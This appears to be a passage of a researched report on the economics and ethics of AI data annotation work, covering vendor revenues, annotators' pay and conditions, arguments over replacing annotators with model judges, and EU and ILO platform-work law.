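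The theory predicts that annotation will pay more and be harder to enter where model judges take the easy labels, and will pay less and be easier to enter where a model does the expert part. The union report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes two changes at GlobalLogic that reduced what a rater needed to know. Andrew Lauzon, one of the raters who lost their jobs there in 2025, said his managers told raters to ask Gemini instead of spending an hour on their own research. In late 2024, according to Communications Workers of America, Google stopped encouraging raters to skip specialist material they didn't understand and had them rate the parts they did understand.

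However, annotation doesn't fit the assumption about bundles very well. An accounting clerk has to do whatever tasks remain, but an annotation vendor can send each task to a different person. A generalist who loses easy labeling work doesn't move on to medical labeling, because the vendor hires doctors for that. As generalists lose work, average pay in annotation can rise even if no individual annotator is paid more.

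### Spending and revenue

The best revenue figures are for Mercor, because journalists have seen its financial documents. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. That is 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies 2025 revenue of about $360 million.

Gross revenue includes what Mercor pays its contractors. They receive about two-thirds of it according to 茄子, and 60% to 70% according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. Contractors therefore received roughly $410 million in six months, more than Mercor's total revenue in 2025. In July, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said that revenue had reached an annual rate of $2 billion, twice the rate four months earlier.

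Mercor may have taken some of this business from rivals. Its rival Scale AI lost Google as a customer in 2025 after Meta announced that it would buy 49% of Scale. According to Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Google had reportedly supplied about $150 million, or 20%, of Scale's revenue, so Scale's total was about $750 million. Mercor's first-half revenue, projected over a year, was about $870 million higher than in 2025. Customers leaving Scale could explain only part of that growth, so total spending on human data has probably risen.

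Surge AI, another large vendor, had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024, according to a Forbes estimate cited in 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026). Silva cites a forecast that data work will bring in $10.2 billion in 2034. Given Surge's revenue and Mercor's expected annual rate of $2.8 billion by the end of 2026, that forecast seems either to use a narrower definition of data work or to be far too low.

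Estimates of Chinese spending on AI training data conflict. 虎嗅网 puts the core budget for advanced training data at one to two billion yuan, or roughly $150 million to $300 million. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes report that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms alone. The two estimates may cover different kinds of data or suppliers, and neither comes from published accounts.

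Mercor plans to pay contractors a shrinking share of its revenue. Its gross margin, the share left after paying contractors and other direct costs, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. It expects 46% next year and 56% in 2030, according to 茄子. Contractors could receive at most 44 cents of each dollar of revenue in 2030, compared with about 67 now, so Mercor's revenue would have to grow by half to keep their total pay the same.

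One possible reason is that Mercor is moving into simulated software environments, where a model can learn a task by attempting it. Some researchers think these could replace human feedback in certain areas. In July, Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, a startup that builds such environments.

### How many people do the work

Nobody has a reliable count of annotators. Communications Workers of America estimates that the makers of the leading models use "likely tens of thousands", based on the size of contractors operating in the United States, but says the number can't be determined from public data. Developers disclose little that would help. According to Silva, Amazon, Google and Meta all refused in 2025 to say which annotation services they used.

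According to 凤凰网, Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, gives the same number of contractors and puts their total pay at more than $4 million a day. That fits the revenue figures, since two-thirds of $2 billion a year is about $3.7 million a day.

If $4 million a day is split among 30,000 contractors, each earns an average of about $930 a week. That is about 9 hours of work a week at $100 an hour, or 21 at $45. The average contractor therefore seems to work part-time, and together they do the work of roughly 7,000 to 16,000 full-time employees. At $15 an hour, the same money would pay for about 47,000 full-time employees.

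Mercor's *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) gives a much larger figure, "more than five million experts in our network getting paid" to train models. If five million people shared $4 million a day, they would each get less than $6 a week. The figure probably includes everyone who has signed up, like the 500,000 workers that Amazon claimed for Mechanical Turk.

Adding up vendors' figures would count some people more than once. Agencies that recruit people to train OpenAI's models manage more than 10,000 contractors, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026). OpenAI is one of Mercor's main customers, so these 10,000 may overlap with Mercor's 30,000. Some people also work for several vendors. Sara Kubik, a lawyer and Mercor contractor, had worked for two other training companies, according to The Lowdown Blog's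 *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026), a repost of a Wall Street Journal article.

### Pay for generalists and specialists

Specialists' advertised rates are many times what generalists report earning. PYMNTS reports the highest of these advertised rates, and Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, describes a more typical offer to professionals.

| Work | Hourly pay in the US | Evidence |
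|---|---|---|
| Data work, mostly for contractors of big technology companies | $15 (median) | Survey, April to July 2025 (Communications Workers of America) |
| Copywriting for Mercor | from $45 | Job advertisement seen by one worker (凤凰网) |
| Specialised professional work | $100 or more | Recruiters' offers, November 2026 (Malone) |
| Legal work by attorneys | $400 | Recruiters' advertised rate, October 2026 (PYMNTS) |

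The survey figure is what people said they earned, while the other figures are rates offered. Recruiters have a reason to advertise their highest rates, and a contractor on $400 an hour may get only a few hours of work. Even so, a gap this large is unlikely to come only from how the figures were collected.

In China, subcontracting produces a similar gap. 虎嗅网 describes a five-million-yuan order that passed through several firms until the price fell to 1.5 to 3 yuan an item (about $0.22 to $0.44). Only the first 5% of the data was carefully annotated, and the rest was padding. A single record of a real user's behaviour, by contrast, can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan. Buyers have started training models with and without each supplier's data, and they permanently drop suppliers whose data doesn't help.

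Autor and Thompson's theory predicts high pay for difficult tasks, but the table isn't a proper test of it because it compares different people doing different jobs. A proper test would follow pay for the same occupation as language model judges took over its simpler tasks, and no vendor has published that data.

The little evidence on generalists' pay over time suggests that it rose for reasons other than their work becoming more expert. Some raters of Google's search results earned as little as $10 an hour until 2023, when a campaign by the Alphabet Workers Union won them an immediate raise to $14.

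A worker with a doctorate told Communications Workers of America that a vendor had recruited specialists in biology, then gave them the same tasks as everyone else. Another worker with a doctorate complained that pay stayed the same whatever people did. This fits the theory that pay depends on the expertise a task requires and not on the worker's qualifications.

The theory also predicts that employment will fall as the work gets harder, yet Mercor's business is growing quickly. New tasks can explain this, since Autor and Thompson found that occupations that gain tasks tend to grow. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* reports that Autor and three other economists found that people doing new kinds of work earn a premium because few have the necessary expertise. Writing criteria for a language model judge is this kind of new work.

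That premium could shrink as more people look for these jobs. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Katya, the former content marketer who joined Mercor, lost her earlier work to ChatGPT. If models replace more writers, more writers will compete for jobs training models, and vendors will be able to pay less.

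### Cancelled projects and pay cuts

A high hourly rate does not guarantee steady work. Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later, while she was saving for the deposit on a flat. Several days later, on a Sunday evening, it offered her another job, with a training call 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

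A larger case involved Musen, a project that employed about 5,000 people. Mercor replaced it with one that paid less per hour, according to AI Productivity, a website that retells Wall Street Journal reporting. Mercor said the new project offered "steadier task volumes" and let people work more hours. If hourly pay fell by 20%, for example, a worker would need to work 25% more hours to earn the same amount.

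Many of these shocks start when a client leaves. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Meta stopped using Mercor after a data breach in March 2026. Scale AI cut 200 employees and 500 contractors after Google and other customers left. None of these clients left because a language model judge could do the work. Google also ended its contract with Appen in 2024 and said that the work would go to new suppliers.

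### A survey of American data workers

The most detailed survey comes from TechEquity, an advocacy group, and the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America. Between April and July 2025, they surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. Respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Some were content moderators or writers, so the results aren't limited to annotators.

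Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance through their employer.

Unpaid time lowers the real hourly rate. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said their employer paid them for this time. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight without pay earns $11.76 for each hour at the computer. 53% received no pay for the tests they took to qualify for jobs, and 26% received none for training.

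Time limits can also reduce pay. A Telus worker described having five minutes to check a video that might last three hours. If the check took ten minutes, Telus paid for only five. A former worker for Outlier, another annotation platform, had two hours to get a model to break its rules and earned nothing if the attempt failed. More than half of the people whose employers set expected times said these were often too short for accurate work, so time pressure also affects the human labels that researchers use to check judges.

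The work was insecure in other ways. The typical respondent had been with their employer for one year. Vendors had suspended 31% of respondents at some point, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. Only 14% said the standards they had to meet were completely clear.

Some of the work is also distressing. Employers had asked 70% of respondents to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most respondents said they could opt out or change projects, but 11% said they would lose their job if they refused to sign. A Telus worker who had watched videos of people dying and animals being tortured worried that opting out would leave no tasks. Sixty-two percent of respondents said their employer provided no mental health support.

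### Training a replacement

In the same survey, 36% believed they were training AI to do their own jobs, and 52% believed they were training it to do other people's. These figures measure expectations rather than actual job losses. One AI trainer on Google projects had a specific reason to expect this: "We've rated AI tasks that were literally about rating AI tasks."

Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer for the contractor Accenture, said her team's AI tool could not check all 400 of the client's style guidelines, which the writers at first thought would protect their jobs. Then the client began cutting the guidelines to about 200. Kirk expected the client eventually to accept poorer writing to save on wages. If she is right, a tool can replace people without matching their work, and annotators might still lose their jobs to a language model judge that fails a replacement test.

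Specialists have similar worries. Katie Williams, a video editor who captioned and rated clips for Mercor, told Futurism she had joked to friends that she was training AI to take her job. Kubik, the lawyer, rejected the idea that AI would replace lawyers but thought it might replace some legal assistants. Her prediction matches Autor and Thompson's theory, with AI taking over the simpler legal tasks first.

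### How typical the respondents are

TechEquity and AWU-CWA tested the questionnaire for their *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* on union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through worker networks. They told respondents that the results would inform policy proposals and support worker organisations. People with complaints had more reason to answer than people who were content. A random sample of 160 would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, but no formula can correct for people choosing whether to take part.

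Who responded to the survey probably affects some answers more than others. An hourly wage is a matter of record, and $15 is close to the $14.50 that Silva reports for Appen's US raters after their 2023 raise. Judgements about whether training was adequate, or whether AI will take someone's job, depend much more on who responded. The survey also provides little information about specialists, because Mercor was not among the respondents' main employers.

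Many respondents wanted to stay if pay and conditions improved, because they valued remote work and flexible hours. A third had a disability, and some interviewees could not have done an ordinary job outside the home.

### Contractors' terms around the world

SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that investigates multinational companies, reviewed news reports, union statements and company publications for a 2026 study by Silva. It found at least 30 firms that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia. Amazon seemed to use 18 of them, while Google and Microsoft used 15 each. The list is probably incomplete because it includes only public relationships.

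Silva argues that clients have great power over pay. A single client can supply between 14% and 48% of a vendor's revenue, while clients can choose among many vendors. Telus tells investors that losing a major contract is a serious risk and that large clients may press for lower prices. This is good evidence of bargaining power, but it doesn't show how much that power lowers wages.

SOMO relied on Fairwork, a research project that rates online labour platforms using interviews, surveys and documents, for its evidence on working conditions. Fairwork had assessed only four of the 30 firms, and all four scored below 5 out of 10. Two guaranteed the local minimum wage, one protected workers' freedom to organise, and none guaranteed a living wage. Appen told SOMO that it had since set rates at or above the local minimum wage. Scale AI called the assessment "overly subjective in key areas" and said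 its safeguards keep earnings at or above the minimum.

Four firms are too few to represent the industry, and campaigners and reporters are more likely to write about vendors where something has gone wrong. There is broader evidence that conditions vary by country. Fairwork's surveys of online workers found that workers in poorer countries had substantially worse conditions than those in richer ones, even when both did the same tasks equally well for the same client.

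### Accounts from Kenya

Kenya's Data Labelers Association campaigns for better pay and mental health care, and for an end to strict non-disclosure agreements. Its members describe much lower pay and more severe distress than most respondents in the American survey reported. For *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) interviewed the association's secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, who used to spend eight hours a day labelling every frame of pornographic videos for an AI data company. He then worked a second job, sending sexual messages to strangers while posing as a chatbot.

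Asia, like other data labellers, developed insomnia, post-traumatic stress disorder and sexual problems, and he eventually left the industry. Koebler reports that many data labellers earn a few dollars a day. At that rate, a day's pay would be less than the median hourly pay in the American survey.

These accounts are good evidence that such harm occurs, but not of how common it is. Asia leads an organisation that campaigns on the issue, and his work with pornography was harder on him than labelling receipts or street signs would have been. The non-disclosure agreements that the association opposes probably also keep some workers from speaking to reporters.

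An interviewee named Ephantus told the Pulitzer Center that most workers at Mindrift, an AI training platform, receive nothing for their first month's work. He estimated that perhaps 10 in every 100 stay, and said the company then asks for another 100 recruits. Mindrift confirmed that its workers can refer people they know. Payment records for one group of recruits would show whether his estimate is right, and whether Mindrift withheld their pay or rejected their work.

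## Ethical arguments for and against the substitution

People who argue about replacing annotators often confuse three questions: whether a developer should use a judge for a task at all, what the developer owes the people who lose the work, and what readers of the results should learn about who or what produced the labels. A developer might be right to switch to a model but wrong to let its annotators go on six days' notice or to publish the new labels as human ones.

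### Sparing people from disturbing material

Chiang and Lee argued in 2023 that models should read violent or hateful text in place of people, because reading it harms people and a model can do it instead. Annotators' accounts support the claim of harm. Krista Pawloski, a Mechanical Turk worker who helped lead Turkopticon, writes in In These Times that some tasks for training YouTube's moderation system exposed workers to hundreds of disturbing images, including beheadings.

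*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of language model judges, accepts that automating annotation can look like the more ethical choice, but argues that these jobs are many people's main income and that employers should improve the conditions instead. Employers could improve them considerably, since most respondents to the survey of American data workers had no mental health support from their employer.

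A second reply is that people still see the hardest cases. Suppose a contractor has 100 annotators who review 20,000 clips a day, of which 1,000 are disturbing, so each person sees 10 disturbing clips. The contractor then has a model sort the easy clips and send 2,000 doubtful ones to people, including 600 disturbing ones. The total number of disturbing clips people see falls by 40%, but if the contractor keeps only ten annotators, each sees 60 a day.

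If a model easily recognises the worst material, it could instead leave people the milder cases. A contractor can check by counting how much of the worst material each remaining annotator sees. For now, models can't take over all of this work, since no model judge passed AltRA-Test on how hateful a post was. The argument therefore supports using models as a first filter and limiting each person's exposure.

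### Cheaper evaluation for small groups

Language model judges are often cheap enough for university groups that can't afford annotators. If a group would never have hired anyone, using a judge takes no work from annotators and lets more people outside the large companies test those companies' models.

That defence doesn't apply to the main buyers, the companies that develop the models, because they can afford annotators. Their savings don't automatically reach workers. A developer could use the savings to pay its remaining annotators more, but Mercor, for one, plans to pay its contractors a shrinking share of its revenue.

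*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* compares judges with Mechanical Turk, which researchers once praised as cheap, diverse and easy to scale. Later studies reported declining data quality and criticised the site's very low wages. This history is a reason to look beyond the first year's savings, though it doesn't show that judges will develop similar problems. For example, small groups still need some human labels to check and correct a judge, and since September 2026 they can no longer buy them on Mechanical Turk.

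### Whether bad jobs are worth keeping

Much annotation work is badly paid and insecure, so some people see no reason to preserve it. Pawloski cites a 2016 Pew study in which more than half of Mechanical Turk workers earned less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. But she also remembers being glad to do some tasks, such as helping to train an AI to find brick kilns in satellite images, which would help to track child labour.

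The argument also depends on the workers finding something at least as good. Annotation may be the best job available to many of them, including the American data workers who could not do an ordinary job outside the home.

Some of the worst features of these jobs, such as unpaid waiting time, are employers' choices and not requirements of the work. Appen's American raters won their 2023 raise without any change in their tasks. Employers can therefore improve a bad job without abolishing it, although a client that has to pay more may switch to a model sooner.

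A more hopeful version of the argument is that models will improve bad jobs. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), a study of labelling errors in datasets, expresses the hope that crowd workers will adopt language models and become more efficient and skilled.

Many Mechanical Turk workers adopted language models, but Veselovsky and colleagues treated this as a threat to human data. A customer who pays for an independent human opinion does not get one if the worker submits a model's answer. The hope that workers will benefit from using models is more realistic when the customer only wants a correct label and lets the worker choose the tools, but that customer can often use the model directly.

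### Consent and a share of the gains

Pawloski also makes the best-known argument against the substitution, which is that annotators' labels helped make the models valuable, but the workers didn't know what they were building and their pay didn't reflect its value. She writes that she and others worked "all while training the algorithm that would one day replace us". Requesters on Mechanical Turk used pseudonyms, and she once said "Hey Google" into a microphone 72 times in a day for a client that never gave its name.

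The usual defence of the substitution is that the workers received the payment they agreed to. People often sell work that later makes their own jobs unnecessary, and a technician who writes a repair manual has no automatic claim on the money it saves. This defence is sound only if the buyer kept to the agreement and the workers knew roughly what they were agreeing to. According to Pawloski, requesters on Mechanical Turk could reject finished work and refuse to pay, with no consequences. Silva describes a platform used by Google that made workers give up their right to collective legal action.

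Consent and compensation also need separate treatment. A requester could have told Pawloski its name, the task's purpose and whether it planned to reuse the data, though not, in 2008, that models would one day do much of the site's work. Even full information might not have raised her pay, because a worker who needs the money may knowingly accept a bad offer.

The case for giving annotators a share of the gains is much stronger for the group than for any individual, because each person's contribution is hard to measure. Anthropic used more than 100,000 human comparisons for Constitutional AI. Removing any one of them would hardly have changed the model, though together they clearly mattered.

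No one has shown that a model took over the work in any of the six main layoff cases, so calling them replacement goes beyond the evidence. The complaint about consent doesn't depend on replacement, because if a requester hid the purpose of a task, it wronged the worker whether or not a model later did the work.

### Losses in poorer countries

The Cairo Review's *AI's Dark Secrets* (2026) argues that multinational companies should protect data workers worldwide and take responsibility for their wellbeing, because richer countries receive the benefits of AI. Applied to substitution, the argument is that the people who lose work are those least able to bear the loss. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) presents a way to combine model and human labels, and warns that fully replacing annotators could harm the economy and worsen exploitation.

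The evidence supports only part of this argument. Sama's layoffs in Nairobi show how little protection workers had when a client left, but that case had the weakest link to automation. The other layoffs with known numbers were in Ireland and at American companies. Nobody has shown that models displace annotators in poorer countries more often than elsewhere. The evidence is stronger that annotators in those countries work under worse conditions. Silva adds that companies can move data work quickly across borders, which puts pressure on governments to weaken their labour laws.

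Defenders of the substitution reply that it creates specialist jobs. It does, and some go to people outside the richest countries, since physicians with experience in dozens of countries wrote the criteria for HealthBench. But someone who labelled video in Nairobi can't take a job that requires a medical or law degree. New specialist jobs may therefore offset the losses in total employment without helping the people who lost their jobs.

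### Whose judgement counts

If one model replaces many annotators, a single standard of what is offensive or helpful can replace their differing views. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* raises this objection about contested tasks such as detecting hate speech, where disagreement among annotators is informative.

The loss from replacing annotators with a model judge depends on who the annotators are. Most of the MT-Bench annotators were graduate students, a fairly narrow group. A single model would be a much poorer substitute for the 123 annotators of DICES-350, who came from many demographic groups.

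One reply is to prompt the judge for several perspectives. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that models prompted to answer for a demographic group tend to understate the differences among its members. Prompting a model to estimate what share of annotators would choose each label works better, though it doesn't identify who those annotators are. In either case, the operator can only check the answers by asking people from the groups concerned, so some human annotators are still needed.

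Asking a group's members for their views can reveal problems that even an accurate prediction of those views would not. A person can object to the question itself, for example by pointing out that a category of "harmful" speech includes the ordinary slang of their community. A judge that returns only a label from a fixed list does not alert the operator to such problems.

### When models grade models

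A company may rely on an evaluation to decide that a model is safe to release. If one model wrote the answers and another graded them, perhaps no person read any of them. Critics object that nobody can then be held accountable for the result.

Like language model judges, human annotators were seldom answerable for their judgments. Most were anonymous to the public, and many had signed non-disclosure agreements. The people who design an evaluation and act on its results are responsible for it, even when they use a model as the judge, and that includes checking the judge's verdicts for errors.

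However, replacing human annotators with models removes witnesses, which can reduce scrutiny but also increase privacy. The public learned about the intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses because annotators at Sama spoke to the press. A model labelling the same footage would probably not have done so, but it would have spared the people in the videos from being watched by strangers.

Operators reply that people can audit a sample of the verdicts. A random audit finds common faults more reliably than rare ones. If a fault affects 1% of a judge's verdicts, a sample of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one affected verdict. If it affects 0.1%, the chance is 18%. Even a common fault can be hard to notice if it is concentrated in one kind of item, like the questions about former states' capitals in Yue and Vance's experiment.

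Auditors should also record their own verdict before they see the judge's. An auditor who starts from the judge's explanation may approve mistakes that an independent reader would catch. Zheng and colleagues' annotators were often willing to change their choice after seeing GPT-4's.

Finally, an audit needs someone with the power to reject the result. EU law already requires platforms that manage workers by software to have people check the software's decisions. Those people must have the competence, training and authority to override them, and must be protected from dismissal for doing so. The rule doesn't cover judges that grade AI models, but a developer could adopt the same standard for its auditors.

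### Disclosing who or what produced a label

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, propose that anyone who uses a judge answer 45 questions about it. Some are technical, such as which version of the model they used, when, and with what prompt. Others concern values, such as whose values their criteria embed, whether they should measure the concept at all, and how the social impact of the evaluation compares with that of the alternatives.

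The last of these leaves room to discuss displaced annotators, but none of the 45 questions is directly about whether the judge replaced paid workers or what those workers earned. The full list is also long enough that many researchers will probably skip it. A paper or model report could cover the essentials in a few lines:

- which labels came from people, which from a model, and which from both
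- the exact model and prompt, and whether the judge is related to the models it graded
- how the researchers recruited and paid the annotators, and whether they could use language models
- how many verdicts people checked, how the researchers chose them, and how often people and judge agreed

The third item matters because, given Veselovsky and colleagues' findings, researchers who report only that they used crowd workers may be presenting a model's labels as human ones without knowing it.

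Companies would also have to disclose their suppliers, which Amazon, Google and Meta have refused to name. Silva notes that Amazon screens the data vendors in its cloud marketplace for security, but there is no sign that it checks working conditions. Without the vendors' names, outsiders can't easily test a company's promises about how it treats annotators.

### Platform work law at the end of 2026

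The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, includes online work in its definition of a platform, although it is mainly associated with drivers and couriers. Mondaq's legal commentary *The EU Platform Work Directive* lists remote micro-tasks and online freelancing among the work covered. To meet the definition, a platform must also use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them.

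If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. A human must make any decision to suspend or dismiss a worker. Platforms must explain how their systems make decisions about accounts and refuse payment. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) adds that platforms must give workers a private channel to communicate and organise. Mechanical Turk's workers had to find each other on Reddit and Facebook.

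Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Several others, including Sweden and Bulgaria, have adopted parts of the rules. Simet and Bacciarelli count eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. The EU's Court of Justice can fine late countries, but until a country acts, workers there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports unions' warnings that some governments plan to weaken existing labour law.

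In June, members of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted Convention 193 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the kinds of work the convention addresses.

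The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers platform workers whatever their employment status, although countries may exclude limited categories of workers. Workers can ask for a written explanation of decisions that harm their access to work, and for a review if a platform withholds their pay or closes their account. The convention guarantees a minimum wage only to employees, and countries only have to consider extending that guarantee to freelancers.

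The convention takes effect twelve months after two countries have registered their ratification, so it can't bind anyone before June 2027. After that, it binds only the countries that ratify it.

Both texts cover people hired through intermediaries. Under the directive, an intermediary's workers must have the same protection as those the platform hires directly, if necessary by making both companies liable. The convention leaves each country to divide the responsibilities. For annotators, the more important limit is where they work:

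| Annotator | Platform Work Directive | ILO convention, once in force |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancer in Italy on an American platform | Applies through Italian law | Applies if Italy ratifies |
| Freelancer in Germany on the same platform | Must wait for a German law | Applies if Germany ratifies |
| Employee in a contractor's office in Dublin | Probably adds little | Probably adds little |
| Freelancer in Kenya on a foreign platform | Does not apply | Applies if Kenya ratifies |
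| Employee in a contractor's office in Nairobi | Does not apply | Unclear, even if Kenya ratifies |

The directive protects only people who work inside the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters, so it doesn't cover an annotator in Kenya even if the client is European. Under the convention, the law of the country where someone works should preferably govern their terms of work, but a Kenyan court might struggle to enforce an order against a company with no office in Kenya.

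Office staff such as Covalen's and Sama's are already employees, and their employers may not count as platforms, so they depend mostly on ordinary national labour law. Neither text imposes general duties on a client that simply buys labels from a vendor, as Meta or Google did in most of the layoff cases. A law that covers such a client would have to give it duties over its supply chain. Silva points to the EU's corporate due diligence directive, which will cover the largest technology companies, although lawmakers have weakened it.

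Neither the convention nor the directive prevents a company from replacing annotators with a model or requires it to compensate them. The convention bans dismissals on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds, but it sets no notice period or severance pay. The directive can help indirectly, because a freelancer whom a court recognises as an employee gains any notice and redundancy rights that national law provides.

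### Comparing the remedies

Most proposed remedies answer only one of the three questions:

| Remedy | What it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and severance | Treatment of people who lose work | Usually leaves out freelancers and recent hires |
| Profit shares | Treatment, through a share in the gains | Hard to decide who qualifies and for how much |
| Bargaining through worker associations | Treatment, and sometimes the decision to replace | The client can move the work elsewhere |
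| Disclosure in papers and model reports | What readers know about the labels | Pays workers nothing |
| Required human samples | Whether the judge is good enough, and who checks it | Creates little work |

An advantage of notice and severance is that nobody has to prove why the work ended. Dismissed annotators need money whether they lost their jobs to a model, a cheaper contractor or a project's cancellation. The typical respondent in the American survey earned $15 an hour for 29 hours a week, so four weeks' pay would be $1,740. The rules would have to count short and irregular service, since many of Covalen's staff had not worked there long enough to qualify for statutory redundancy pay.

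A profit share fits the complaint about unrewarded contributions more closely, but it is harder to run. A developer that makes no profit would owe nothing, so a levy on revenue might work better. The number of claimants is also very large. Dividing $100 million among the 500,000 people who had at one time signed up for Mechanical Turk would give each person $200. Paying by the number of tasks completed would be fairer, but it is possible only if the platforms still have the records.

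Worker associations have already helped workers. Pawloski writes that Turkopticon helped more than 1,000 workers reverse mistaken suspensions and kept a database of over half a million reviews of requesters, but it could not stop Amazon from closing the site. The Alphabet Workers Union's campaign won Appen's raters their raise, and Google ended Appen's contract the following year. The timing doesn't prove retaliation, but the case shows how little power workers have when they bargain with a vendor and the client controls the money. An agreement that included the client could require it to give notice before moving work to another vendor or to a model.

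A journal or regulator could require people to label a random sample of items before anyone relies on a judge's scores, with extra items from groups or topics where errors are likely. This rule would mainly improve the quality of evaluations. It would do very little to protect jobs, because 200 labels at six minutes each take only 20 hours.
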